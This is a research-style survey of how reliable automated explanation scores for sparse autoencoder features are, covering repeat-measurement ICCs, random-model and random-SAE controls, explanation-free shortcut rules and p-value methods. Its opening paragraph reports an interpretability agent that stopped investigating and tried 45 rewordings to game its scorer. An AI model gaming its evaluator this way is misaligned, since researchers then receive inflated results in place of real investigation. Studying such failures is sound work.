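An agent that can see its own score may stop investigating. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave an agent tools for testing hypotheses about a feature and for scoring its explanations. In one run, the agent tested four theories, then stopped investigating and tried 45 rewordings in pursuit of a 2% improvement. If 45 rewordings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best will beat the average by about 2.2 points. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation outperformed both the agent and EleutherAI's standard pipeline. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that everything they tried tended towards gaming the scorer.

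Searching for a feature involves the same kind of selection as revising an explanation. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), an agent looking for a feature related to Portuguese retrieved the 80 most active features on each of several passages. It then widened the search to 500 and compared the remaining candidates over repeated probes. After so many comparisons, the activations the agent used to choose a feature are weak evidence that it chose correctly. The benchmark evaluates the chosen feature separately.

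### Measuring the same feature again

In practice features differ in their true scores, so a high score is partly deserved. How much of it will survive a second test depends on how much of the variation in scores is noise. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this:

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score varies when researchers repeat the measurement. The ICC is 1 when each feature's score is the same every time and 0 when the scores contain no stable differences between features, though estimates can fall slightly below 0. If scores are roughly normal, the ICC is also the fraction of a feature's lead over the average that we should expect to remain when it is tested again. For example, if the average is 0.5 and a feature scored 0.8, its expected score on the next test is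 0.65 with an ICC of 0.5 and 0.53 with an ICC of 0.1.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a July 2026 study from ETH Zürich, estimated ICCs for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity on two models, Apertus-8B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The researchers aimed for about 250 features per experiment and changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

- *Corpus*: they explained and scored the same features on the Pile (a mixed collection on which both models' SAEs had been trained), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and computer code.
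- *Draw*: they wrote and scored five explanations of each feature, each from a different random ten of its 100 top-activating passages.
- *Explainer*: they compared Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini.
- *Paraphrase*: they scored each explanation and three rewordings of it on the same passages.

Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, then the ICC for Apertus-8B. The study treats values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good.

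| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation made little difference to simulation and detection scores, but drawing different passages changed them greatly. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording changed. The explanations varied much less than the scores. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variables. Its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Repeated explanations can therefore agree while their scores differ, so checking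 the stability of the scores requires repeating the scoring too.

The ICC for draws counts shifts shared by all features as noise, so the near-zero values do not by themselves mean that the features changed rank. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score over all features was −0.12 in one draw and 0.52 in another. If each feature had received its own independent random sample, an average over some 240 features should vary by only about 0.02. The five draws' averages on Apertus-8B were similar to those on Pythia-160M and in the same order. Something common to all the features in a draw, perhaps the choice or order of the test passages, therefore probably moved their scores together.

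The rankings are better evidence that features' scores changed relative to one another, since a shift that affects every feature equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The study compared the ten highest-scoring features in each pair of draws. Two random lists of ten from 240 features would share 0.4 features on average. For simulation, the overlap was no better than chance on either model. For detection and purity, it was between one and just over two times the chance level. For fuzzing, it was about five or six times chance, still only two or three features out of ten. When only the wording of the explanation changed, detection's top-ten lists shared about nine features. However, detection rankings are fairly crude, because ten activating and ten non-activating passages allow scores only in steps of 0.05, so many features tie.

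The researchers are more cautious about the low ICCs for corpora, because a feature may really behave differently in different kinds of text. One Pythia feature got explanations about bacteria and disease on three corpora and about computer viruses on code. Each of the four explanations described part of what the feature responds to, and each scored well in simulation. But agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, both general collections of web text, and the researchers attribute that to sampling noise.

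They also estimated how much each choice contributed to the variation in scores, and added a comparison of three SAE architectures. These are percentages, again with Pythia-160M first:

| Source of variation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
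| Paraphrase | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| Architecture | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The columns add up to about 100% without counting differences between features, so the table compares these five sources only with one another. Architecture contributed almost nothing except to detection on Apertus-8B, where the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.70 and the other two averaged 0.62. Even that gap may come from the pipeline, because BatchTopK averaged only 0.62 in the explainer experiment, which used the same corpus and had Gemini Flash write the explanations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* also notes that automated scores rarely separate SAE architectures with statistical significance.

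The percentages are approximate, since the researchers didn't test every combination of choices. They used one layer of each model and a single scorer, Gemini Flash. The study describes its scoring passages as held out, but it also lists a feature's ten highest-activating passages as both the explainer's examples and the positive examples for detection, so overlap may have raised some scores. Changing the scorer may matter less than changing the passages. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way of training SAEs, replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the judge and found correlations above 0.81 between the two sets of scores for every method it compared. But a uniformly harsher judge would not lower the correlation, so absolute scores from different judges may still not be comparable.

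The ETH researchers recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws as a minimum check. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top-ranked features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Repeated draws require more evaluation runs, but researchers can't tell from a single draw whether a feature's rank would hold in another.

### What fresh passages leave uncorrected

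A clean split removes the bias from reusing data but leaves less data for each step, which is a serious constraint for rare features. In the ETH study, 258 of the Pythia features had at least one activating passage on the Pile, but only 143 had ten. Separate sets for writing, choosing and final scoring would need several times as many passages.

Using held-out passages also does not correct for the number of tests. Suppose researchers accept any explanation that scores at least 0.7 on held-out data. An explanation with a true score of 0.5 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a 2.3% chance of passing, so about 23 out of 1,000 such explanations will pass even though the test is fair. Limiting these false positives requires a correction for multiple testing. If the researchers report the highest of the 1,000 held-out scores, its expected value is again 0.82, because they have used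 the held-out data to select the explanation.

New data also will not fix a badly designed test. For example, non-activating passages chosen at random rarely reveal that an explanation is too broad. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines structural shortcuts, another flaw that new data will not fix, in which the way a test is built gives away answers that should depend on the explanation.

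## Control comparisons for explanation scores

A score supports a claim only if it would have been lower had the claim been false. Researchers usually compare scores with chance. A detection score of 0.75 is above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the scorer was probably not guessing. But an untrained model might produce the same score, and so might a test that reveals its answers. To check, researchers remove the claimed property, keep everything else the same, and score again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes doing this with many randomised networks, whose scores would also provide a p-value.

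The four main controls test different claims:

| Control | What changes | What stays the same | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | The language model's weights | The text, the SAE training method, the explainer and the scorer | The feature reflects something the model learned |
| Random SAE | The features' directions or activation patterns | The language model and the text | Training the SAE found the feature |
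| Wrong explanation | The explanation | The feature, the passages and the way of scoring | The score depends on what the explanation says |
| Explanation-free rule | The scorer, which a simple rule replaces | The test passages and their correct answers | Doing well on the test requires the explanation |

### Random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of them. One kind of copy replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomised the rest. A third was the model before any training. They also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector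 every time it occurred.

For each SAE they explained 100 randomly chosen features and calculated a fuzzing AUROC, using Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while scores for the noise version were near chance. In the smallest models, the trained versions scored higher than the randomised ones by a clearer margin. Detection scoring gave similar results, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high detection scores for SAEs trained on a random GPT-2. Those SAEs did not find the same features when trained from a different random seed, so the paper suggests checking reproducibility as well as scores.

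A random network can have features that are easy to explain because it still gives each word a consistent representation. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few components out of many, x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few components are active. If one component represented the word "Stark" before the multiplication, an SAE may still find it afterwards. One feature in a randomised Pythia model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company. Others responded to "trainers", "papers" and "small".

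The explanation "activates on the word 'Stark'" is true of such a feature and would deserve a high score. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may faithfully describe the simple computation that a random network performs. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argued that single-token features are the easiest to explain, since a scorer only has to look for the token. According to the thread, Anthropic's first SAE paper, in 2023, had already found many single-token features in a one-layer model with random weights, along with others that its researchers could not interpret.

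This reply is convincing about the features but less so about the explanations. The explainer wrongly described the "Stark" feature as nouns for people or things that possess or have authority over something. It described the "trainers" feature as people who train others, units of measurement and technical abbreviations. A random model's high average score may therefore come from a mix of correct descriptions of simple features and vague descriptions that happen to help the scorer.

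Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models by measuring how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If pᵥ is the share of the activation that falls on token v, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

A feature that activates only on "Stark" has an entropy of zero, and one that activates equally on eight words has an entropy of log 8. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models the entropy tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, only the trained version had features that responded to many different tokens and still had high-scoring explanations. An average over all features hides this difference, so it would be fairer to compare trained and random models on features with similar entropy.

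A high explanation score from a random model counts against using the score as evidence that the trained model has learned a concept of apology, but not against the claim that feature 4217 activates on apologies.

### Random SAEs

An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept one of the two at or near random values and trained the rest. Most of their results come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features per SAE. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

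- *Frozen Decoder*: the directions stay at their random starting values.
- *Soft-Frozen Decoder*: the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- *Frozen Encoder*: the encoder's weights stay random, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

To measure interpretability, GPT-4o-mini explained 200 random features from each SAE, and each explanation was tested by detection on 50 activating and 50 random non-activating passages. The main scores were 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. For BatchTopK, a common SAE design, the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.88.

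The baselines also scored close to the trained SAEs on two other tests. In sparse probing, researchers pick the one feature that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and use it alone to predict the label. The baselines scored 0.69 and the trained SAEs 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that chance matches among so many features can inflate this score. In causal editing, researchers change the features active on "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan but still gives French as its language. Here the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72.

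Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the baselines match trained SAEs. The probing figure comes from the Frozen Decoder and the editing figure from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, so no single baseline achieved both. When the researchers repeated training with three random seeds, trained SAEs did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, while chance alone would produce about three. The interpretability scores come from a single training run of each SAE.

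The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because training could change its directions a great deal within the constraint. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees. If it turns towards a target that was at right angles to it, its cosine with the target reaches 0.6, whereas two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of this model's activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the decoder's directions have practically no chance of reaching the true direction of any given feature, but they could still move much closer to it.

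Detection scores depend only on when a feature activates, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder. Only the Frozen Encoder sets activation patterns largely at random, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so training the encoder evidently matters a lot. Even so, a researcher who accepted every explanation scoring above 0.7 would accept explanations for about 22,000 of the Frozen Encoder's 73,728 features.

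Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how SAEs are currently evaluated, not a verdict against SAEs. They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In one version, where some features were much rarer than others, three of the four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. They recommend the random baselines as a minimum test that new designs should clearly outperform.

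### Wrong explanations

A simpler control pairs the feature with another feature's explanation. Paulo and colleagues found that randomly assigned explanations scored about the same as guessing under detection, so detection passes this test. But a shuffled explanation is usually about a different subject, which makes it easy to beat. "Expressions of apology" should outscore "names of chemical compounds" even if the feature actually responds to polite letters in general.

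A harder test is whether a score falls when an explanation is only partly wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* runs this test by altering the list of inputs that express a concept, instead of rewriting the explanation. The Missing Labels test drops each input on the list with 50% probability, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The Extra Labels test adds randomly chosen inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. If the original concept was correct, either change should lower the score.

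Suppose a feature activates on 100 out of 10,000 passages, and the correct explanation picks out exactly those 100. The narrow version picks out 50 of them, and the broad version picks out all 100 plus 100 others. Treating activation as simply on or off, the scores are:

| Score | Correct | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
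| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Half the passages that the broad explanation picks out are wrong, but this barely lowers balanced accuracy because 100 mistakes are few compared with 9,900 non-activating passages. The penalty is even smaller for rarer features. For a feature that activates on one passage in 10,000, doubling the number of passages picked out lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.00005.

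The paper tested 18 scores on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in each test. Five passed:

- Pearson correlation
- cosine similarity
- F1
- intersection over union, the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and express the concept, divided by the number that do either
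- AUPRC, a summary of precision and recall over all thresholds

Recall, balanced accuracy and AUROC failed the Extra Labels test, and precision failed the Missing Labels test. Plain accuracy and Spearman's rank correlation failed both. Two scores gave mixed results.

Correlation passed only when the researchers drew test inputs evenly from the whole dataset. On real neurons, extra labels lowered the score 99.9% of the time with this sampling, but only 60% of the time with the usual simulation test set of half top-activating and half random inputs. Standard detection has a similar weakness. It uses equal numbers of activating and random non-activating passages, so its accuracy equals balanced accuracy, which extra labels lowered for only 54% of real neurons.

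These failures affect which explanation scores highest. In a second experiment, the researchers used neurons whose correct concepts they already knew and checked how well each score ranked correct neuron-concept pairs above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random ranking gives nearly 0, correlation averaged 0.88 with even sampling and 0.66 with the half-and-half test set. Passing both label tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity, for instance, passes both but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

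### Rules that ignore the explanation

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examines how well a simple rule can do without the explanation or the words of the passage. Its main test uses fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Each run has up to 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones, and a language model judged whether the marked tokens in each passage fitted the explanation.

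The number of marks distinguishes activating passages from non-activating ones. In an activating passage, the program marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage. In a non-activating passage, it marks n tokens, where n is the average number of tokens with nonzero activation per activating passage, rounded up. Suppose feature 4217 has activations of 10, 2 and 1 on the first three words of "sorry for the delay". Only "sorry" is marked, but all three words count towards n. If the other activating passages are similar, each activating passage has one mark and each non-activating passage has three.

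Non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average, and activating passages had 1.9. A rule that answers "yes" unless a passage has exactly n marks achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which were given the explanation and the text.

The count rule has an advantage because it is given n, which the program calculates from the real activations. A second rule does not use n. It answers "yes" whenever a passage has fewer marks than the highest count in the run, and it scored 0.905. Because this rule was devised after seeing the data, it was then fixed in advance and tested on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for a Gemma model, the count rule again scored much higher than the language models, 0.981 to 0.794, but the evidence for the second rule was inconclusive.

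Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not the marks, so the author rebuilt the marks from the public code. The rebuilt runs reproduced the stored order of the passages in all 2,030 cases he checked, which makes a serious error in the rebuilding unlikely.

The position of the marks also reveals which passages are activating. Neuronpedia cuts these GPT-2 passages to 17 tokens centred on the strongest activation, so the ninth token nearly always has a mark in activating passages. In non-activating passages, the program places the marks with a fixed random seed, which almost never marks the ninth token. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark scored 0.979. The same cropping would spoil a simulation test. Predicting an activation of 1 on the middle token and 0 everywhere else gave an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations.

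EleutherAI's current software no longer centres its passages by default, but it has a comparable flaw. In non-activating passages, it always marks the token at the same position, and only 4% of activating passages have a mark there. A rule based on that position scored 0.978. Detection avoids this problem because it shows the scorer unmarked passages.

### Credit for recognising the right excerpt

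In simulation, a scorer can earn credit in two ways: by predicting which excerpts have high activations overall, and by predicting which tokens within an excerpt have the highest. The usual correlation r combines them. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* uses a standard identity to separate them:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' real and simulated average activations, weighted by excerpt length, and r_w is the correlation that remains after subtracting each excerpt's average from its tokens' activations. The share of variance between excerpts is η² for the real activations and η̂² for the simulated ones. The first term is therefore the part of the score that comes from matching variation among tokens within excerpts, and the second is the part that comes from matching differences between excerpts.

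In the earlier example, the "don't stop" feature had real activations of 0, 2, 10, 0 in one excerpt and 0, 0, 4, 0 in the other. The simulator predicted 8 for "stop" and 0 for everything else, and scored 0.91. The excerpts' real averages are 3 and 1, so 8 of the 88 units of squared variation lie between excerpts, and η = √(8/88), or about 0.30. Of the 0.91 score, 0.80 comes from within excerpts and 0.11 from between them.

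A predictor that assigned 3 to every token in the first excerpt and 1 to every token in the second would score exactly η, or 0.30, without distinguishing any token from its neighbours. No predictor that gives all the tokens in an excerpt the same value can score higher.

For 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI had explained, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. Knowing only the average activation of each excerpt would therefore have given a higher average score than GPT-4's simulations from the explanations. No real scorer knows those averages, but a much cruder rule also outscored GPT-4. OpenAI's files list the five top-activating excerpts first, and predicting 1 throughout those five and 0 throughout the rest scored 0.227. GPT-4 did not see this order, so it could not have used the rule.

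An explanation should often get credit for telling excerpts apart. For example, the explanation "expressions of apology" should get some credit for predicting higher activation in a letter of apology than in a football report. But a single correlation doesn't show how much of the score came from this easier task. The paper compared GPT-4 with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text. Jev scored higher, at 0.197, but about three quarters of its lead came from differences between excerpts, and it had no lead in rank correlation.

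### Passages without the shortcuts

A test on new 64-token passages from web text removed the position cue by varying where the strongest activation fell. Each of the 49 features had about five activating passages and five random ones. Predicting activation on the middle token now gave a correlation of 0.003. Jev averaged 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the real explanation did better for 46 of the 49 features. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from within passages. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary open model, scored 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The explanations therefore contain information about which tokens activate a feature, and a scorer can use it without help from the test's design.

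Shuffling the explanations would not have revealed the shortcuts on its own. The author trained a small model to predict activations on Neuronpedia's centred passages using the explanations, and it scored 0.526. The same kind of model trained without any explanations scored 0.438, or 83% of that. Shuffling the explanations cut the first model's score to 31% of its original value, but this drop exaggerates how much the right explanations contributed, because a wrong explanation can mislead a scorer.

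For this reason the paper counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best explanation-free rule on the same passages and the score from a shuffled explanation does not. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing scores fail this standard, but the language models were not necessarily counting marks. When the author gave non-activating passages the same pattern of marks as activating ones, the count rule's score fell to 0.499, or chance. Llama 3.1 70B's score, 0.861 on the original passages, changed by only 0.001, so the model can't have been relying on the marks alone. It may still have picked up clues from the text, such as marks on unlikely words.

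Another scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used the position cue. Its acceptance rate for activating passages was 24 percentage points lower when there was no mark in the centre. Llama's rate was only 4 points lower on the same passages, which suggests that Gemini's gap wasn't just due to those passages being harder to judge.

The paper does not show that published rankings of features are wrong. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the new passages and 0.51 with the scores of the middle-token rule. These correlations did not meet the criterion, fixed in advance, for concluding that the cue had distorted the ranking. Centring also did not explain why Jev's scores were higher on Neuronpedia's passages, where they averaged 0.478. When the author varied length and centring separately, shorter passages raised the score by 0.084 and centring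 made almost no difference.

However, the ranking test is weak evidence that the rankings are right. It involved one scorer and 49 features. When the author added a position cue to some features, the test never reported a distorted ranking. But the cue barely changed the ranking, so it is unknown whether the test would detect a serious distortion.

The paper recommends reporting the best rule that uses no explanation beside every score, giving non-activating passages the same distribution of marks as activating ones, and stating how much of a simulation score comes from within excerpts. It also recommends cutting passages at random positions and including the special token that marks the beginning of a text. When activations were recalculated on Neuronpedia's passages, their median correlation with the stored activations was 0.08 without this token and 0.98 with it.

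## Turning one feature's score into a p-value

A p-value depends on the null hypothesis as much as on the score. In Paulo and colleagues' detection test, each feature was active in half of its 200 passages, and the median explanation let the scorer classify about 75% of the passages correctly. For 150 correct answers out of 200, the p-value is less than one in a billion if the null hypothesis is that the scorer guesses at random, but about 0.07 if the null hypothesis is that the scorer's true accuracy is no higher than 70%.

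### Choosing what to reject

The usual null hypothesis is that the feature and the explanation are not associated. With enough data this is easy to reject, because even a vague or partly wrong explanation tends to be somewhat associated with the feature. For example, if feature 4217 responded only to apologies, the explanation "polite phrases in business letters" would still pass the test, because business letters contain more apologies than most text.

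Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, tested labels for neurons in an image classifier. They searched Google Images for each label and compared the neuron's activations on those pictures with its activations on pictures found for other labels. They rejected the null hypothesis of no difference in 19 of 20 tests. The neuron labelled "cross walk" was active on 91% of its 47 test pictures and on 29% of the others. They also rejected the null hypothesis for the neuron labelled "mountain, bushes", although its activations differed much less.

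Another option is to set a minimum standard, such as a balanced accuracy above 0.7, and include every value up to 0.7 in the null hypothesis. *Second-generation p-values* (2017) argues for null hypotheses that cover a range of values, because rejecting a single value may not rule out others that are practically the same. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses null hypotheses of this kind for the behaviour of whole models. One example is that a model asked to summarise a famous novel writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time.

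The 0.7 minimum is a judgement about what is useful, and researchers should fix it before they see the scores. They also need to state how they chose the test passages, since 0.7 is much harder to reach with close negatives than with random ones. Testing against a minimum also requires more data. An explanation with a true accuracy of 75% needs about 500 passages for an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level.

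### AUC and the Mann–Whitney test

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, describe INVERT, a method that labels neurons in image classifiers and attaches a p-value to each label. It measures how well a neuron's activation separates images that show a concept from images that do not, using the AUROC, or AUC for short:

AUC = (number of pairs in which the concept image has the higher activation) / (n₁ × n₀)

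Here n₁ is the number of images with the concept, n₀ is the number without it, and each pair contains one image of each kind. Multiplying the AUC by n₁n₀ gives the statistic U of the Mann–Whitney test, a standard test of whether two groups of measurements come from the same distribution. If they do, the AUC averages 0.5, and without ties its standard error is

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀)]

Bykov and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet images, 50 from each of 1,000 classes. For a single class, the standard error of the AUC is 0.041, so an AUC of 0.58 is enough for a two-sided p-value of 0.05. For a broader category with 5,000 images, an AUC of about 0.508 is enough, although a neuron with that AUC is nearly useless for recognising the category. In one of their examples, a poor explanation had a p-value of 0.35, while all of INVERT's explanations for the same neuron had p-values below 0.005.

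A statistically significant label can still be wrong. INVERT labelled one neuron "African chameleon", and the label was significant at the 5% level. When Bykov and colleagues added 100 images with Chinese or Latin watermarks to the dataset, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

*VFUSE* (2026) applied the Mann–Whitney test to SAE features as well, using it on 12,288 of them to find features associated with virulence in protein models. SAE features are inactive on most inputs, which creates many ties. INVERT's formula gives no credit for a tie, so a feature that never activates would have an AUC of 0. The usual fix is to count each tie as half a win, which gives such a feature an AUC of 0.5, and to adjust the standard error.

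### Permutation tests

A permutation test also gives a p-value, but it needs no formula for the standard error and works for any score. Suppose a scorer rates how well each of ten passages fits "expressions of apology", and five of the passages activate feature 4217. The active passages get ratings of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3, and the inactive ones get 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The active passage has the higher rating in 23 of the 25 possible pairs of one active and one inactive passage, so the AUC is 0.92.

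If the ratings had nothing to do with the feature, any five of the ten passages would have been equally likely to be the active ones. There are 252 ways to choose five passages out of ten, and four of them give an AUC of at least 0.92. The p-value is therefore 4/252, or about 0.016.

With more passages there are too many labellings to list, so researchers shuffle the labels at random and calculate

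p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

where B is the number of shuffles and b is the number of shuffles with a score at least as high as the real one. In the example, 999 shuffles would give a b of about 16 and a p-value of about 0.017.

Calculating the p-value as b/B can give zero, which is a serious problem when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and those 30 will remain significant after any correction for multiple testing. The same would happen with 30,000 SAE features.

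Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real labelling as one of the possible ones. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact, one of which is that no shuffle repeats another or the real labelling. If repeats are possible, the formula gives a p-value slightly larger than the exact one. For two groups of five, 100 shuffles and b = 0, the formula gives 0.0099, while Phipson and Smyth calculate an exact p-value of 0.0080.

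The number of passages limits how small a p-value can be. Ten passages can be labelled as two groups of five in 252 ways, and only one of these separates the groups perfectly in the right direction, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/252. The table compares this limit with the limit for testing against a minimum standard of 70% accuracy, which is the probability that a scorer with that true accuracy gets every passage right.

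| Passages in each group | Possible labellings | Smallest p-value against no association | Smallest p-value against accuracy of at most 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000005 | 0.0008 |

A two-sided test doubles the values in the third column because it also counts perfect separation in the wrong direction. With B random shuffles, the p-value also cannot fall below 1/(1 + B), which is 0.001 for 999 shuffles. That is small enough for a single feature, but corrections for multiple testing require much smaller values for a catalogue of thousands.

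The Mann–Whitney and permutation tests both assume exchangeability, meaning that under the null hypothesis every assignment of the labels to the passages is equally likely. A cue that reveals which passages are active, such as the number of marks in a fuzzing run, breaks this assumption. Shuffling also cannot test the 0.7 standard directly, because it simulates no association rather than a weak one.

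### Tokens from the same passage

Exchangeability also fails when researchers treat related measurements as independent. A typical simulation test has 640 tokens, but they come from only ten passages. If the scorer misunderstands one passage, it may get dozens of tokens wrong at once. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1 between tokens in the same passage, 640 tokens estimate an average about as precisely as 88 independent tokens would. A test that treats all 640 as independent gives p-values that are far too small.

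The exaggeration can be much greater when a model generates many answers to each prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimates that treating every row of data as independent would have inflated the effective sample size of one measurement more than a hundredfold. It therefore treats each prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit.

For text, the remedy is to resample or shuffle whole passages, or whole documents if several passages come from the same one. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), which uses 4,303 questions about 1,508 documents, draws documents at random with replacement, includes every question about each document drawn, and recalculates the average. It repeats this 10,000 times to show how much the average would vary between samples of documents. Resampling single questions would treat the sample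 as about three times larger than it is.

This procedure, called a cluster bootstrap, can also test whether a score exceeds a minimum standard. A researcher recalculates balanced accuracy for each resample and rejects the null hypothesis if fewer than 5% of the results are at or below 0.7. The method is unreliable with only a handful of documents, because so few cannot represent the variety of a corpus.

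Simulations in *Change-point analysis of textual data* (2026) support resampling whole documents to calculate p-values. When words within a document were related, every other method tested produced too many false positives, while resampling documents kept the error rate closer to the intended level.

In a permutation test, how to shuffle the labels depends on where they vary. If all tokens in a passage share a label, they must still share one after shuffling. If labels differ within a group, researchers can shuffle them within that group. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compares attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and shuffles their labels only within each layer because heads in the same layer share inputs.

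For a simulation score, a researcher can pair each passage's predicted activations with another passage's real activations, keeping both in token order. If activations peak in the middle of every passage, that shared pattern raises the scores of the shuffled pairs too, so it cannot produce a small p-value by itself.

Shuffling whole passages instead of individual tokens raises the smallest attainable p-value. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026), which shuffles labels between whole groups of data, notes that with M distinct labellings, the p-value cannot be below 1/M. Two groups of five passages can be labelled in 252 ways, so the smallest attainable p-value is 1/252, however many tokens each passage contains.

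### The best of many concepts

Another problem with the p-values is that INVERT tests each neuron's concept on the same images it used to choose that concept. It searches 1,473 concepts (the 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories), can also combine them, as in "dog OR llama", and keeps the one with the highest AUC. Bykov and colleagues do not describe any correction for this search.

If a neuron were unrelated to all 1,473 concepts and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.005 would be over 99.9%. Such a neuron's highest AUC among the 1,000 single classes would average about 0.63. Many of INVERT's labels would still pass a corrected test, because an AUC of 0.9 for a single class is almost ten standard errors above 0.5. Output neurons provide better evidence for the method because their correct labels are known. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT chose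 the correct class for 73% to 87% of output neurons, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection, an older method.

A permutation test can account for the search by repeating it in every shuffle:

1. Shuffle the neuron's activations among the images and leave the concept labels in place, so that overlapping concepts still overlap.
2. Calculate the AUC for every concept and record the highest.
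3. Repeat this B times, and let b be the number of shuffles whose highest AUC is at least as high as the real one.

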